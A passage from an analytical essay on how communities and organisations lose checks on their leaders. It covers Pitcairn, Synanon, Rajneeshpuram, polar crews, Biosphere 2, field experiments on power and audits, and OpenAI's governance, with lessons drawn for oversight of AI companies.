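Much of this comes from the men Hill punished, and McLoughlin, who calls him a "slightly insane old busy body", takes their side. But the written sentence Hill passed on Buffett survives and is as strange as his enemies claimed. Nechtman has found that Hill's account of his earlier life was at least partly true, which would have made the lie about his authority harder to spot.

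Hill lost power because he threatened people strong enough to disarm him. Visiting naval officers were a less dependable check. Benton and Clulow (2025), in *How Not to Possess an Island*, found that rival groups of islanders got these officers to support their schemes, including bids to rule the island. An officer staying for a few days probably knew little beyond what each side told him.

### The 1838 constitution

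A warship called at Pitcairn in November 1838. Its captain, Elliott, wrote in *Captain Elliott's Report* that the 99 islanders urgently wanted a chief, above all to deal with lawless whaling crews. He drew up a constitution, and the islanders adopted it the next day.

The election rules in Elliott's *The Laws* gave a vote to every native-born man and woman over 18 and to anyone who had lived on the island for five years. Voters elected a magistrate each New Year's Day. The magistrate had to be native-born, according to the Pitcairn Islands Study Center, so an outsider like Hill could not have held the office. He governed with a council of two, one elected and one he appointed. In the oath Elliott wrote for him, he swore to keep a register of his proceedings and to answer to the Queen or her representatives.

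Pitcairn's charter was good for its time, with yearly elections, votes for women and a written record that visitors could inspect. Its weakness was that the Queen had no representative on the island, so serious criminal cases had to wait for the next warship.

### The abuse that British officials missed

Britain gained much more formal power over Pitcairn during the twentieth century, but it still governed from far away. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Pitcairn Islands* explains that the governor makes the island's laws and the elected council only advises. Since 1970 the governor has been the British High Commissioner to New Zealand, based more than 3,000 miles away. Brocklesby (2025), in *How do you solve a problem like Pitcairn?*, describes a 1989 visit in which the governor travelled eight to ten days each way to spend five days on the island. He concludes that there was "little to no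 oversight of day-to-day business".

The island had a police officer, but it was always an untrained resident. According to the Pitcairn Court of Appeal's *Christian v R (No 2)* (2006), several administrators had wanted to send an outsider because the islanders seemed unable to enforce the law on one another. No professional officer arrived until 1996. The island's court seems to have convicted nobody between 1962 and 1999, which could have meant either that there was no crime or that nobody was reporting it.

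In 1996 an allegation of rape on Pitcairn reached the Foreign Office in London, which asked Kent Police to investigate. A man admitted to offences against a child, but the authorities only cautioned him, partly because the island had no copies of the English laws he had broken. They then sent a British officer, Gail Cox, to train the island's own officer. Further allegations in 1999 led to a full investigation.

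Prosecutors laid 96 charges against 17 men, on and off the island, and courts convicted eight of them, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Compensation for the victims of child sex abuse on Pitcairn* (2008). Seven stood trial on Pitcairn in 2004, and the judges found six guilty. Those six made up about a third of the island's adult men, and their offences ran from 1964 to 1999. The eight convicted men included a recent mayor, as the chapter *Pitcairn* notes, and a man who had been the island's magistrate in the 1980s. A girl who wanted to complain would have had to go to her abusers' neighbours and relatives, or to the abusers themselves.

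The six appealed, arguing among other things that the relevant English law had never been published on Pitcairn. Five Privy Council judges in London rejected this in *Christian and Ors v The Queen* (2006), because the men had known that such acts were crimes. One of them, Lord Hope, added that the abuse had lasted so long because of the "poor state of supervision exercised over its affairs by the colonial authorities". He thought the offences proved in court were almost certainly a small part of the total, and found it scarcely credible that the other islanders hadn't known.

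The trial court had criticized Britain less, finding that English justice on Pitcairn existed in practice and not just on paper. But that court was deciding whether it was fair to prosecute the men, so it mattered that English law applied and that they knew it. Lord Hope was asking why nobody had enforced the law for more than thirty years.

After the trials, Britain paid for a full-time police officer from New Zealand and a resident family adviser. Independent reviewers also checked on child safety. Duddridge (2014), a British minister, told Parliament in *Pitcairn Islands* that the third review made 21 recommendations and that officials had carried out most of them. These measures put outsiders on the island, where a child could reach them. Elections could not have done this. The islanders later elected one of the eight convicted men as mayor, and he returned to the office in January 2026.

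### How Synanon closed exit and then voice

Charles Dederich, a recovering alcoholic, founded Synanon in Santa Monica in 1958 so that drug addicts could live together and stay off drugs. It had two firm rules, no drugs and no violence. Its main practice was the Game, a session in which members attacked one another's faults as harshly as they liked. A kitchen worker could call a manager a fraud, and in the early years members could criticise Dederich too. But they had to obey orders without complaint once the Game ended.

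The first change at Synanon was that leaving became harder. Synanon had expected its residents to recover and leave, but in the late 1960s Dederich decided that they would relapse outside and should stay for life. By then people who had never been addicts were also joining, and some gave the group their savings or property. Many members lived on remote sites, and their children lived apart from them in a Synanon school. Someone who left could therefore lose their home, their job and contact with their child. Members called those who left "splittees" and came to see them as traitors.

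Over the next few years, members lost ways to challenge Dederich. In 1973 he broke Synanon's rule against violence by pouring a drink over a woman's head during a Game. Nobody held him to account, and adults later began hitting teenagers whom the courts had sent to Synanon. Synanon then declared itself a religion with Dederich as its highest spiritual authority, so criticising him became a kind of heresy. His relatives and lieutenants filled the board of directors.

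In 1977 Dederich pressed the men to have vasectomies, though he didn't have one himself, and later told couples to separate and take new partners. Many of those who objected left, so each demand drove out the people most likely to resist the next one, as in Hirschman's example of the railway. Those who stayed had given up so much that it was painful to think he might be wrong.

Outsiders had noticed trouble years earlier. The San Francisco Examiner criticised Synanon in 1972. Synanon sued for libel, and the paper's owner paid $600,000 to settle in 1976, which gave other newspapers a reason not to criticise the group. A small weekly, the Point Reyes Light, investigated anyway and later won a Pulitzer Prize. In 1978 a grand jury in Marin County reported evidence of child abuse and criticised local officials for failing to supervise the group.

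By then Synanon had guns and its own security force. In September 1978 attackers fractured the skull of Phil Ritter, a former member who was seeking custody of his daughter. The next month two members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had just won a case against Synanon. It bit him, but he survived. Police searched a Synanon property and found recordings in which Dederich talked about breaking lawyers' legs. They arrested Dederich that December. In 1980 he pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder, and the court put him on probation and barred him from running Synanon.

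It therefore took a criminal court to remove the founder, 22 years after he started the group. Synanon lasted 33 years, until 1991, and would have passed Kanter's test for a successful commune.

### Who spoke for Rajneesh

The Indian guru Rajneesh had as much hold over his followers as Dederich had over his, but he let others run his commune. In 1981 he moved from India to a ranch in Oregon, where his followers built Rajneeshpuram, and for more than three years he gave no public talks. His secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, who also headed the movement's foundation, saw him every day and told everyone else what he wanted. By withdrawing, Rajneesh took away the members' first check, because those who doubted an order could no longer ask him whether he had given it.

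Sheela's circle also controlled the local offices. The followers incorporated their settlement as a city, with a mayor, a court and a police force, and used their votes to take over the council of Antelope, a tiny town nearby. Residents who distrust the people in charge can usually go to the police or the mayor, but here the mayor, David Knapp, worked with Sheela. Her circle secretly recorded telephone calls and conversations, even in Rajneesh's own rooms, which let it learn who was unhappy. Ordinary members found out very little about what the circle was doing.

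Leaving could also be expensive. Helen Byron, who had provided the movement with more than $300,000, sued the foundation, and a jury in Portland found in her favour in 1985.

In the autumn of 1984, members of the circle poisoned food at ten restaurants in the county seat. They hoped to keep residents from voting, so that the commune's candidates would win the county election. The poisoning made 751 people ill and put 45 of them in hospital. Health officials at first blamed careless restaurant workers. Jim Weaver, a congressman from Oregon, publicly accused the commune in February 1985, but he had no proof.

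Most of the roughly 7,000 residents seem to have learned of the crimes from Rajneesh. In September 1985 Sheela and her closest associates left for Europe. Within days Rajneesh accused them of poisoning, wiretapping and attempted murder, and invited the authorities to investigate. Investigators found that the group had also tried to kill his doctor, one of the few people who could see him without going through Sheela, and had plotted to murder Charles Turner, a federal prosecutor. Sheela pleaded guilty to attempted murder and assault in 1986. Rajneesh pleaded guilty to immigration offences and left the country, and the commune broke up before the end of 1985.

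The faction may have acted with its leader's approval. Knapp, who became a witness for the prosecution, told the FBI that Sheela claimed to have discussed the poisoning with Rajneesh. This is weak evidence, because Sheela had a strong reason to claim his approval and her listeners couldn't check. But Rajneesh had started giving talks again in late 1984 and didn't accuse her until after she left, almost a year later. He may have known nothing, or he may have known and found her useful. A chief executive who received every safety report through one deputy could similarly be misled, or could pretend to have been misled.

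### What the three cases can show

The table gives Pitcairn two rows because Hill's rule and the later abuse had different causes and very different lengths.

| Case | First check lost | Warning sign | Who intervened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitcairn under Hill | Independent elders | A flogging for asking to see a law | The islanders, then the navy | About two years from his arrival to his loss of power |
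| Pitcairn, 1964–1999 | None lost, as the island had never had trained police | No convictions in the island's court for decades | Kent Police | About 32 years from the first proven offence to the first investigation |
| Synanon | Expected departure after recovery | The founder broke the rule against violence | Journalists, a lawyer and the police | About five years from that breach to his arrest |
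| Rajneeshpuram | Members' direct contact with Rajneesh | One person relayed all his orders | Rajneesh, then state and federal investigators | About a year from the poisonings to his accusation |

The order of events is the most useful evidence in these histories. Hill filled the council with his own men and took his opponents' guns before he flogged anyone. Dederich ended graduation years before the beatings, and Sheela's circle held the mayor's office before the poisonings. Each time, the checks on the leaders went first, so the violence can't simply have caused their loss. Losing those checks may have made the violence possible, although a domineering leader could also have caused both.

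A single case can disprove a general claim. Pitcairn's governors had the legal right to overrule local leaders throughout the period of abuse, so that right alone is not enough to prevent abuse. Synanon's members criticised one another fiercely every week in the Game and still lost the ability to restrain their founder.

People remember Pitcairn, Synanon and Rajneeshpuram for their failures, and adding more cases selected by outcome in this way would not show how often communities fail. Many communities that never make the news probably also have a revered founder, or one trusted person who passes on the leader's wishes. The warning signs in the table therefore justify asking questions about a community, though they are a poor basis for predicting a crime.

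The delays are also misleading, because they come only from cases that somebody uncovered. If the 1996 allegation had never left Pitcairn, the abuse might have gone on for much longer and would not be in the table.

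## Observations of polar crews and Biosphere 2

Researchers studied Pitcairn, Synanon and Rajneeshpuram because those communities had gone badly wrong. Researchers who study Antarctic crews choose a crew before anyone knows how its winter will go, so they also record uneventful winters. They can ask crew members about one another every month instead of relying on what people remember after a court case.

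### Three winters at the South Pole

The Amundsen-Scott Station, an American research base at the South Pole, is cut off for about eight and a half months each winter. Johnson, Palinkas and Boster studied three of its crews from the early 1990s in *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*. Every month, crew members rated from 0 to 10 how much they interacted with each of the others. They also matched their colleagues to 11 informal roles, such as work leader, social director, peacemaker and clown. The researchers had taken these roles from interviews with people who had wintered there before.

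The crews lived in the same buildings under the same formal organisation, but their social lives differed greatly. In *On the Ice*, Palinkas describes one crew of 27 that stayed a single group, with a core of 16 people, five others with close ties to it, and six who kept more to themselves. Another crew, of 21, split into three cliques of five, with six people in none of them. Scientists mostly spent their free time in the library, while the carpenters, plumbers and mechanics gathered in the bar. The remaining crew fell in between.

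The crew that split had been the most closely knit of the three when winter began. One person organised the dinners and parties that brought scientists and tradespeople together. Around midwinter that person withdrew because of harassment, mainly by one other crew member, and nobody took over. Early on, the crew also agreed that the station manager was the real leader of the work, but by October they were divided over which of three people was.

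The crew that held together had three social organisers, so it could have lost one and carried on. It also had a popular clown from the trades crew who was close to people on both sides. By the end of winter, every member named the station manager as the work leader.

Johnson, Boster and Palinkas (2000) report in *The Evolution of Networks in Extreme and Isolated Environment* that cliques were particularly associated with disagreement about who led the work. The split may have caused the disagreement, since people who no longer spend time together will probably look to different leaders. The loss of the organiser is better evidence that roles matter, because it had a separate cause and the crew became divided as it happened. However, this happened in only one crew.

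The study shows that a manager can keep the title while part of the crew follows someone else, much as Freeman described in the women's movement, but it can't show what effect different formal rules would have had. The split fell short of factional capture, since there is no report that any clique took over the station's stores or radio, but the divided crew reported more tension, depression and anger throughout the winter.

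### Twelve people wearing sensors

*Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 people through ten months at Concordia, a French-Italian station in Antarctica. For two weeks in each of the first, third, sixth and ninth months, the crew wore sensors that detected when two people were face to face within about a metre and a half. At the end of each two-week period, they answered questions about loneliness, mistrust, conflict and how united they felt.

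Unity declined over the winter, while conflict, loneliness and suspicion grew. French and Italian crew members increasingly kept to their compatriots, most of all in the ninth month. People reported more conflict and suspicion in the periods when they spent more time near others. The wearable sensors can't distinguish a quarrel from a friendly chat. Some people also took them off when they wanted to be left alone, so the records probably miss some of the most strained days. Cantisani and colleagues treat the whole crew as a single case.

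Both divided crews split along differences that existed before they arrived, occupation at the South Pole and nationality at Concordia. An AI company may have a similar division between the people who study the risks of its systems and the people who sell those systems.

### What crews tell mission control

*What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) gathered 72 sources on teams that lived and worked together, including Antarctic crews and volunteers in sealed chambers. Few of the sources counted conflicts in comparable ways, and those that did covered at most eight teams. All of these teams reported a conflict, either among themselves or with mission control, by 40% of the way through the mission. None reported more than six conflicts a month within the team, or more than six a month with mission control. Some conflict therefore seems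 normal, and a group steering transformative AI that reports no disagreement for a year may well be hiding it.

In three simulated missions, the commander's daily written reports to mission control got shorter over time. Researchers call this "psychological closing", in which a crew tells outsiders less, raises fewer subjects and prefers to talk to certain people. The reports may also have become shorter just because the work had become routine, and the length of spoken conversations followed no common pattern. But a supervisor who depends on the commander's reports can't easily tell whether they are shorter because the work is routine or because the crew is concealing something.

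Crews also resent outsiders who interfere. Palinkas found that Navy builders at McMurdo, a larger American station, were unhappy in 1989 because officials in Washington had moved much of their work to a civilian contractor. The builders then had to rely on the civilians' good will for tools and supplies, while the officials who made the change didn't have to live with the results.

Bell and colleagues found that closer teams performed better in fire stations and military special forces. For isolated crews, they couldn't tell whether the relationship between closeness and performance was positive or negative. For Antarctic stations, they estimated a correlation of −0.10, with a plausible range from −0.46 to 0.28. The united crew at the South Pole had better morale, but that doesn't prove it achieved more.

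Computer models can't yet fill this gap. *Exploring team dynamics and performance in extended space missions using agent-based modeling* (2025) simulates how different mixes of personalities affect stress, health and performance on a mission to Mars. It has no real crew, so its results depend on its assumptions about personality.

### Crews that know when they will go home

Polar crews are easier to govern than most founding communities. Members know roughly when they will leave, so they can put up with a bad manager until then, and the manager has little time to become irreplaceable. An outside agency appoints the manager and sets the rules, which keeps the crew from becoming a founder's private domain. This also means that polar crews provide no evidence of how members would restrain a founder.

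Agencies also screen people before they go, which removes some obvious risks, but Palinkas found that personality tests taken beforehand predicted poorly how people would cope. The growing mistrust at Concordia and the split at the South Pole both happened in screened crews. An AI company that hires carefully could still divide into factions.

Simulated missions usually share these limits, and volunteers can leave a chamber in an emergency. Biosphere 2 also had a planned end date and a selected crew, but its founders were still in charge. They fought with scientists and eventually with the project's funder.

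### How the Biosphere 2 crew split

Biosphere 2 is a glass building of about three acres in Arizona, containing a rainforest, a farm and a small ocean. Four men and four women went in on 26 September 1991 to spend two years growing their own food and recycling their air and water. John Allen, who had led a commune in New Mexico, created the project with Ed Bass, a Texan billionaire who put up about $150 million. Allen and the chief executive, Margret Augustine, ran it through the company Space Biospheres Ventures.

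Within a year the crew had split into two groups of four. Jane Poynter, Taber MacCallum, Linda Leigh and Roy Walford wanted more scientific research, even if it meant sealing the building less strictly. Abigail Alling, Mark Van Thillo, Mark Nelson and Sally Silverstone supported the managers and the original plan. They feared the others might import food to have more energy for research, which they would have considered a failure of the whole experiment.

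Members of both groups later gave similar explanations. In a documentary quoted in Gizmodo's *Want to go to space?*, Leigh says the main division was over "different ideas of how we would manage the biosphere". Nelson writes on PelicanWeb that power struggles over management made the tensions worse, but that the crew kept working together because anything that harmed the building would also harm them. Walford, from the other group, disliked some of his colleagues but said they had cooperated fully.

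Hunger made matters worse. In the Los Angeles Times article *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2*, Leigh recalls that people sometimes served uneven portions on purpose, to see whether the first in line would take the biggest. Oxygen also fell from 20.9% to 14.5% of the air before the managers pumped more in. Eight people short of food and oxygen might have quarrelled under any management, but this crew divided over the same question as the people outside, and two of its members, Alling and Nelson, were also officers of the company.

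The Seattle Times' *Biosphere 2 Project Charged With Scientific Cheating* (1992) reported that the company made staff sign promises not to speak to reporters, sue, or admit that the promises existed. The managers had a lot to keep quiet. Zimmer (2019) reported in The New York Times that they had hidden three months' food inside before the doors closed, and that staff sent in seeds, vitamins and other supplies about twice a month.

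Late in 1992 the crew began to eat seed stocks that they had not grown inside. By Poynter's account, she told the company's head of public relations about it, and Augustine dismissed her and ordered her to leave. Poynter stayed, because nobody could remove her without ending the experiment. The managers needed the crew to remain inside, so they had less power over Poynter than over an employee who was free to leave. By contrast, arguments about tyranny in space rest on the assumption that whoever controls the air can command obedience.

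### Why the scientific advisers failed

After the early embarrassments, the company brought in 11 outside scientists to restore the project's credibility. Thomas Lovejoy, a biologist at the Smithsonian Institution, chaired the panel. In its 1992 report, the panel praised the vision behind Biosphere 2 but criticised its vague goals and the crew's lack of scientific expertise. The managers accepted some of the advice. They hired a research director, drew up a formal research programme and let scientists pass samples and equipment through the airlocks.

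On 5 February 1993, six of the 11 advisers voted to dissolve the panel. Deseret News' *Biosphere advisory panel disbands in frustration* reports that Lovejoy was frustrated by the lack of progress, while Bass blamed personality conflicts with the managers. In the same article, Eugene Odum, an ecologist on the panel, called the dissolution "a failure of human relationships" and said most members still thought the programme very successful. The managers' defenders say the advisers had exceeded their brief by calling for changes in management. According to Bangor Daily News, which gives the wrong date for the advisers' departure, they complained that the directors hadn't told them about many key decisions.

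The advisory panel could help with research because the managers were willing to change it. The panel couldn't settle who should run the project, because the people who stood to lose their jobs also decided what it saw and whether to follow its advice. It had no vote, no money to withhold and no right to appeal to a court. It could leave, which embarrassed the company, but leaving ended its influence. Outside evaluators at an AI company would be in the same position if the company's leaders could ignore their findings.

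Bass brought in Steve Bannon, a banker and later an adviser to President Trump, to control the project's costs. Tucson Citizen's *Biosphere 2 Trial* (1996) reports that Bannon proposed removing the top managers and resigned in late 1993 when the company refused. A few months later, Bass decided to remove them, but even he couldn't do it alone because he controlled only the financial side of the partnership. Begley's *In The Desert, Big Trouble Under Glass* reports that he asked a federal court to dissolve the partnership. On 1 April 1994, almost 14 months after the advisers had voted to disband, US marshals removed the six managers, and Bannon returned as acting chief executive.

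Bass had the power the advisers lacked, but he used it for his own reasons, telling the court that a venture meant to make a profit was consuming large amounts of cash. A second crew of seven had been inside for less than a month, and nobody asked them to approve the change. Their captain, Norberto Alvarez-Romo, was married to Augustine, which made it hard for the crew to complain through him about the old management and gave the new management a reason to distrust him.

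Alling and Van Thillo thought the takeover had put the crew in danger. Alling wrote that the new managers had changed the locks and cut off the old team's access to safety data. Before dawn on 4 April, she and Van Thillo opened five of the building's doors and broke some glass. She said they wanted to let the crew choose whether to stay. The company fired them both, and the second crew left in September, several months early.

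When Alling and Van Thillo sued the company, Bannon admitted in court that he had promised to shove Alling's five-page safety complaint down her throat. The court ordered the company to pay them $600,000. Bass had been able to replace managers who resisted scientific advice, but nothing in the takeover required their successor to listen to a safety complaint.

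## Experiments on leaders, elections and audits

Biosphere 2's managers resisted criticism before and after the takeover. We can't tell from this history whether power made them resist it or whether people who dislike criticism tend to seek such jobs. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving power to people at random, and they have also used random assignment to test elections and audits.

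### What students did with power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let 162 business students in Switzerland decide how much money other students in the room would receive. Each leader made one anonymous choice, and the followers had no say. In the simplest version, the default gave the leader 220 points and the single follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the follower 60 and so reduced their combined total by 10.

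The researchers varied the leaders' power in two ways. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and reduced their followers' combined points by 180. With one follower and three options, an estimated 39% of leaders chose selfishly. Either change alone raised this to about 60%, and both together raised it to 78%.

These additions changed more than the leader's power. The fourth option tripled the most a leader could gain, so it also increased temptation. With three followers, the same 60-point loss was only 20 points each, which may have felt less harmful. Bendahan and colleagues accept the second point but compare the situation to that of officials who take a little from every taxpayer. Power outside the laboratory often has both features, since the leader of a larger group can usually take more and spread the loss across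 more people.

### Leaders who broke their own standards

In a second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 choices in three stages. The researchers first asked all participants what a responsible leader would choose. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and the leaders knew this when they played. The researchers then picked 72 leaders at random and gave them two more followers in the second stage and the more selfish fourth option in the third. The other leaders kept one follower and three options throughout.

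Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly, only 19% of the more powerful group kept to this in the last two stages, compared with 47% of the less powerful group. More than half of the less powerful leaders who had set this standard also broke it, for an extra dollar each time. In the more powerful group, selfish choices rose clearly only in the third stage, when an option worth an extra three dollars appeared. The smaller rise after they gained followers could have been chance, although followers had mattered as much as options in the first experiment.

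Leaders who had scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of power. The scores were based on how people described themselves, which may not match how honest they were. In earlier experiments that Bendahan and colleagues cite, however, power led to more selfishness among people who cared less about being moral. Character may therefore offer some protection, but a company would be unwise to rely on it alone.

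Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone in their saliva. Mead (2018) then looked for a reason. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told 206 people that they had achieved the best leadership score, but made only half of them "boss" of a group task. They concluded that power makes people more narcissistic. This may explain the Swiss result, but the study didn't repeat the Swiss experiment.

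The Swiss followers couldn't object, leave or identify their leader, and the leaders ran no risk of punishment. The experiments therefore show how some people use unchecked power, but not how much a check would have restrained them.

### Elected and random monitors in Uganda

Ugandan farmers who sell their crops together can bargain for a better price, but each is tempted to sell to a middleman who pays cash at the farm gate. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, describes an experiment with 1,543 members of 50 farmer associations that face this problem. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) published the results in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*.

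About ten farmers played at a time. In each round, every player received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally. With ten players, each coin in the pot returns a fifth of a coin to every player. A player who cares only about money will therefore give nothing, although everyone would double their money if they all gave everything.

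Some groups played six rounds like this. In the others, one player became a monitor after the second round and could spend one coin to take three away from anyone who had given too little. The monitor received ten coins a round but no share of the pot, so the monitor only lost coins by punishing people. Half of the groups with a monitor chose theirs by lottery and half by secret ballot.

Players with a random monitor gave 15% more than players with no monitor. Those with an elected monitor gave 25% more than players with no monitor, or about 9% more than those with a random one. The gap between elected and random monitors appeared in the third round, before any monitor had punished anyone. Players gave almost one coin more in the round after a fine from an elected monitor, and just over half a coin more after a fine from a random one.

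The farmers tended to elect monitors who were male, richer and better educated, but these traits didn't predict how much a group gave. Elected monitors also fined about as many people as randomly chosen ones. Grossman concludes that players accepted an elected monitor's authority more readily. The Grafton's castaways may have obeyed Musgrave for a similar reason after electing him.

The players voted for their monitor only once, so the experiment shows that people obey an elected enforcer more readily, but not that elections make the enforcer behave better. Obedience was useful here because everyone gained when contributions rose, and the game included no outsiders whom the group could harm. The same willingness to obey makes an elected leader's bad plan easier to carry out.

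### When voting doesn't help

Elections for real offices can have the opposite effect. *Elections and Collective Action*, a study of traditional institutions in Liberia, reports that electing clan chiefs reduced contributions to collective efforts and increased protests and riots. Losing a contest for chief probably matters more than losing a vote for monitor in a four-round game, so the elections may have caused more resentment.

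The monitor's incentives and information matter too. *Punishment*, a review, cites another Liberian experiment in which punishment by leaders improved cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from each penalty. In the laboratory experiment *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, giving one person with unreliable information the sole power to punish stopped the punishment of people who had cooperated, but didn't raise overall cooperation. The Ugandan monitors had neither problem, because they saw every contribution exactly and lost money whenever they punished.

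Self-government seems to work when enough members want the rules to succeed. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, used an earlier game to sort people into cooperative and uncooperative groups. Even the uncooperative groups contributed when the experimenters imposed monitoring and heavy penalties, but not when they voted on the rules themselves. In contrast, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, found that groups kept cooperating when members could hand their power to punish to someone willing to use it.

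### Auditing village roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared outside audits with local participation in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its usual annual budget. Villagers elected a team to buy materials and hire workers. The team could steal by billing for sand it never bought or wages it never paid.

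Olken had 283 randomly chosen villages told that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project. The others had the usual chance of about 4%. In some villages he also had 300 or 500 invitations sent out for the meetings where the team explained its spending. In a third of the villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Such meetings normally drew only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults, most of them from the local elite. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one.

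To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Even honest builders lose some sand, so he built four short test roads to measure that loss.

When an audit was not guaranteed, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% when it was. Most of Olken's estimates put the reduction at eight or nine percentage points, though one method gives only about five. The invitations raised meeting attendance by about 40%, but they reduced missing spending by at most three percentage points, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

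Participation did protect some of the money. In villages that received invitations without comment forms, missing wages fell from about 37% to 18%. Olken attributes this to workers coming to the meetings and fighting for their own pay. Nobody had as strong a personal reason to fight over materials such as gravel, and materials cost much more than labour.

The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the returned forms were more favourable, although more money was missing. The heads had apparently given them to people who liked the project. This was factional capture on a small scale, because the people under scrutiny had influenced who could complain.

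### Why the audits worked

J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, notes that many people considered the audit agency corrupt. But the agency inspected one village in each audited subdistrict during construction, which showed the other villages that the threat of an audit was real. The auditors' findings also broadly matched those of Olken's engineers, and villages with worse paperwork had more money missing.

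The auditors then read their results aloud at a public meeting. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked shame, having to repay the money and losing the next election. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6% of spending would go missing in those villages. Voters there could hold the head accountable because they had both the information to judge him and a way to remove him.

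Even so, nearly a fifth of the money was missing in audited villages. The auditors found fault in 90% of them, but the faults were usually skipped procedures or missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Officials also seem to have turned to favours that the auditors didn't check. The project head's relatives became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely reason, though some relatives may have been hired because they were reliable workers.

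His experiment was also brief. Auditors who return year after year, as visitors to Benedictine abbeys do, may learn where to look, but officials have more time to befriend or bribe them.

### Audits that discourage the villagers

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's data and reached a more favourable view of participation. Where an audit was not guaranteed, invitations and comment forms sent through schools cut missing spending from about 30% to 21%, roughly as much as an audit did. Where an audit was guaranteed, about a fifth of the money was missing with or without them.

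Villagers in audited villages were also less likely to attend meetings, speak or raise problems. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people saw less point in monitoring when professional auditors were coming. Olken assigned audits and invitations independently, so the comparison is fair, but it divides his villages into small groups and he didn't design the experiment for it.

If that is right, an audit partly replaces insiders' vigilance. Staff at an AI company might similarly stop raising concerns because they expect outside evaluators to find the problems. In another trial of community monitoring, government performance improved when citizens took part, but several others showed little benefit.

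### From village roads to AI companies

The Swiss leaders could gain a few dollars from each selfish choice, and the Ugandan players were dividing half a day's wage. People who steer AI may gain billions of dollars or lasting political power. We can't simply scale up the results, because larger rewards increase temptation, but a famous executive also has a reputation to lose and may have to answer in court. The students were anonymous, about 21 years old, and had not spent years competing for the job.

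An AI company's decisions are also much harder to measure than a road. Olken's engineers could dig a hole and see how much gravel was there. If a company releases a system early and nothing goes wrong, its leaders may have been careful or lucky. Auditors of AI companies can check whether the leaders ran the tests they had promised and waited for the results. This is similar to checking receipts in Java, and leaders could respond by making their risky choices off the record, such as by deciding informally what to test for.

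The villagers who heard the audit results also used the road and could vote against the village head. A confidential report to an AI company's board doesn't inform people outside the company or give them a vote on its leaders.

The elected Ugandan monitors did better because other people were more willing to cooperate with them. AI systems that follow instructions may work equally hard for an unelected leader, which would remove this advantage of elections. Followers in the Swiss game could not refuse, so the game is a poor model of most workplaces. It may be a better model of a company whose leaders depend mainly on obedient AI systems.

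## Who holds power at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

AI companies now have track records of their own. OpenAI's board tried to remove a founder and failed. Anthropic has set out in detail who can overrule whom, but it became a public company only in November 2026, and hardly anyone has tested its rules. At Meta, SpaceX and Google, founders held most of the votes when last reported.

### The dismissal that lasted four days

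OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit board's control. The board's duty was to make AI benefit humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, who resigned the same day.

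The four directors who dismissed Altman gave almost no details and had nobody ready to take over. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who left with him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left.

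Lassalle silenced critics in the German workers' association by threatening to resign. At OpenAI, the employees threatened to resign in support of Altman, and the threat worked because another company had promised to hire them all.

The letter doesn't prove that 700 people thought the board was wrong. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost that deal if the company collapsed. They could also see which of their colleagues had signed. The directors had explained so little that the staff had no good way to judge the decision.

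An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, though people often describe the episode as a safety-minded board losing to commercial interests. We can therefore learn little from it about what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous release. It does show that a legal right to remove a founder can fail within a week if the staff can leave together and take most of the company's value with them.

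### What OpenAI's foundation can do

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation. That stake is too small to win an ordinary shareholder vote on its own, but the foundation has a separate right to appoint and remove every director, which an agreement with California's attorney general confirms.

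The same agreement lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee could halt only models that failed those thresholds, the company could avoid a halt by setting them low.

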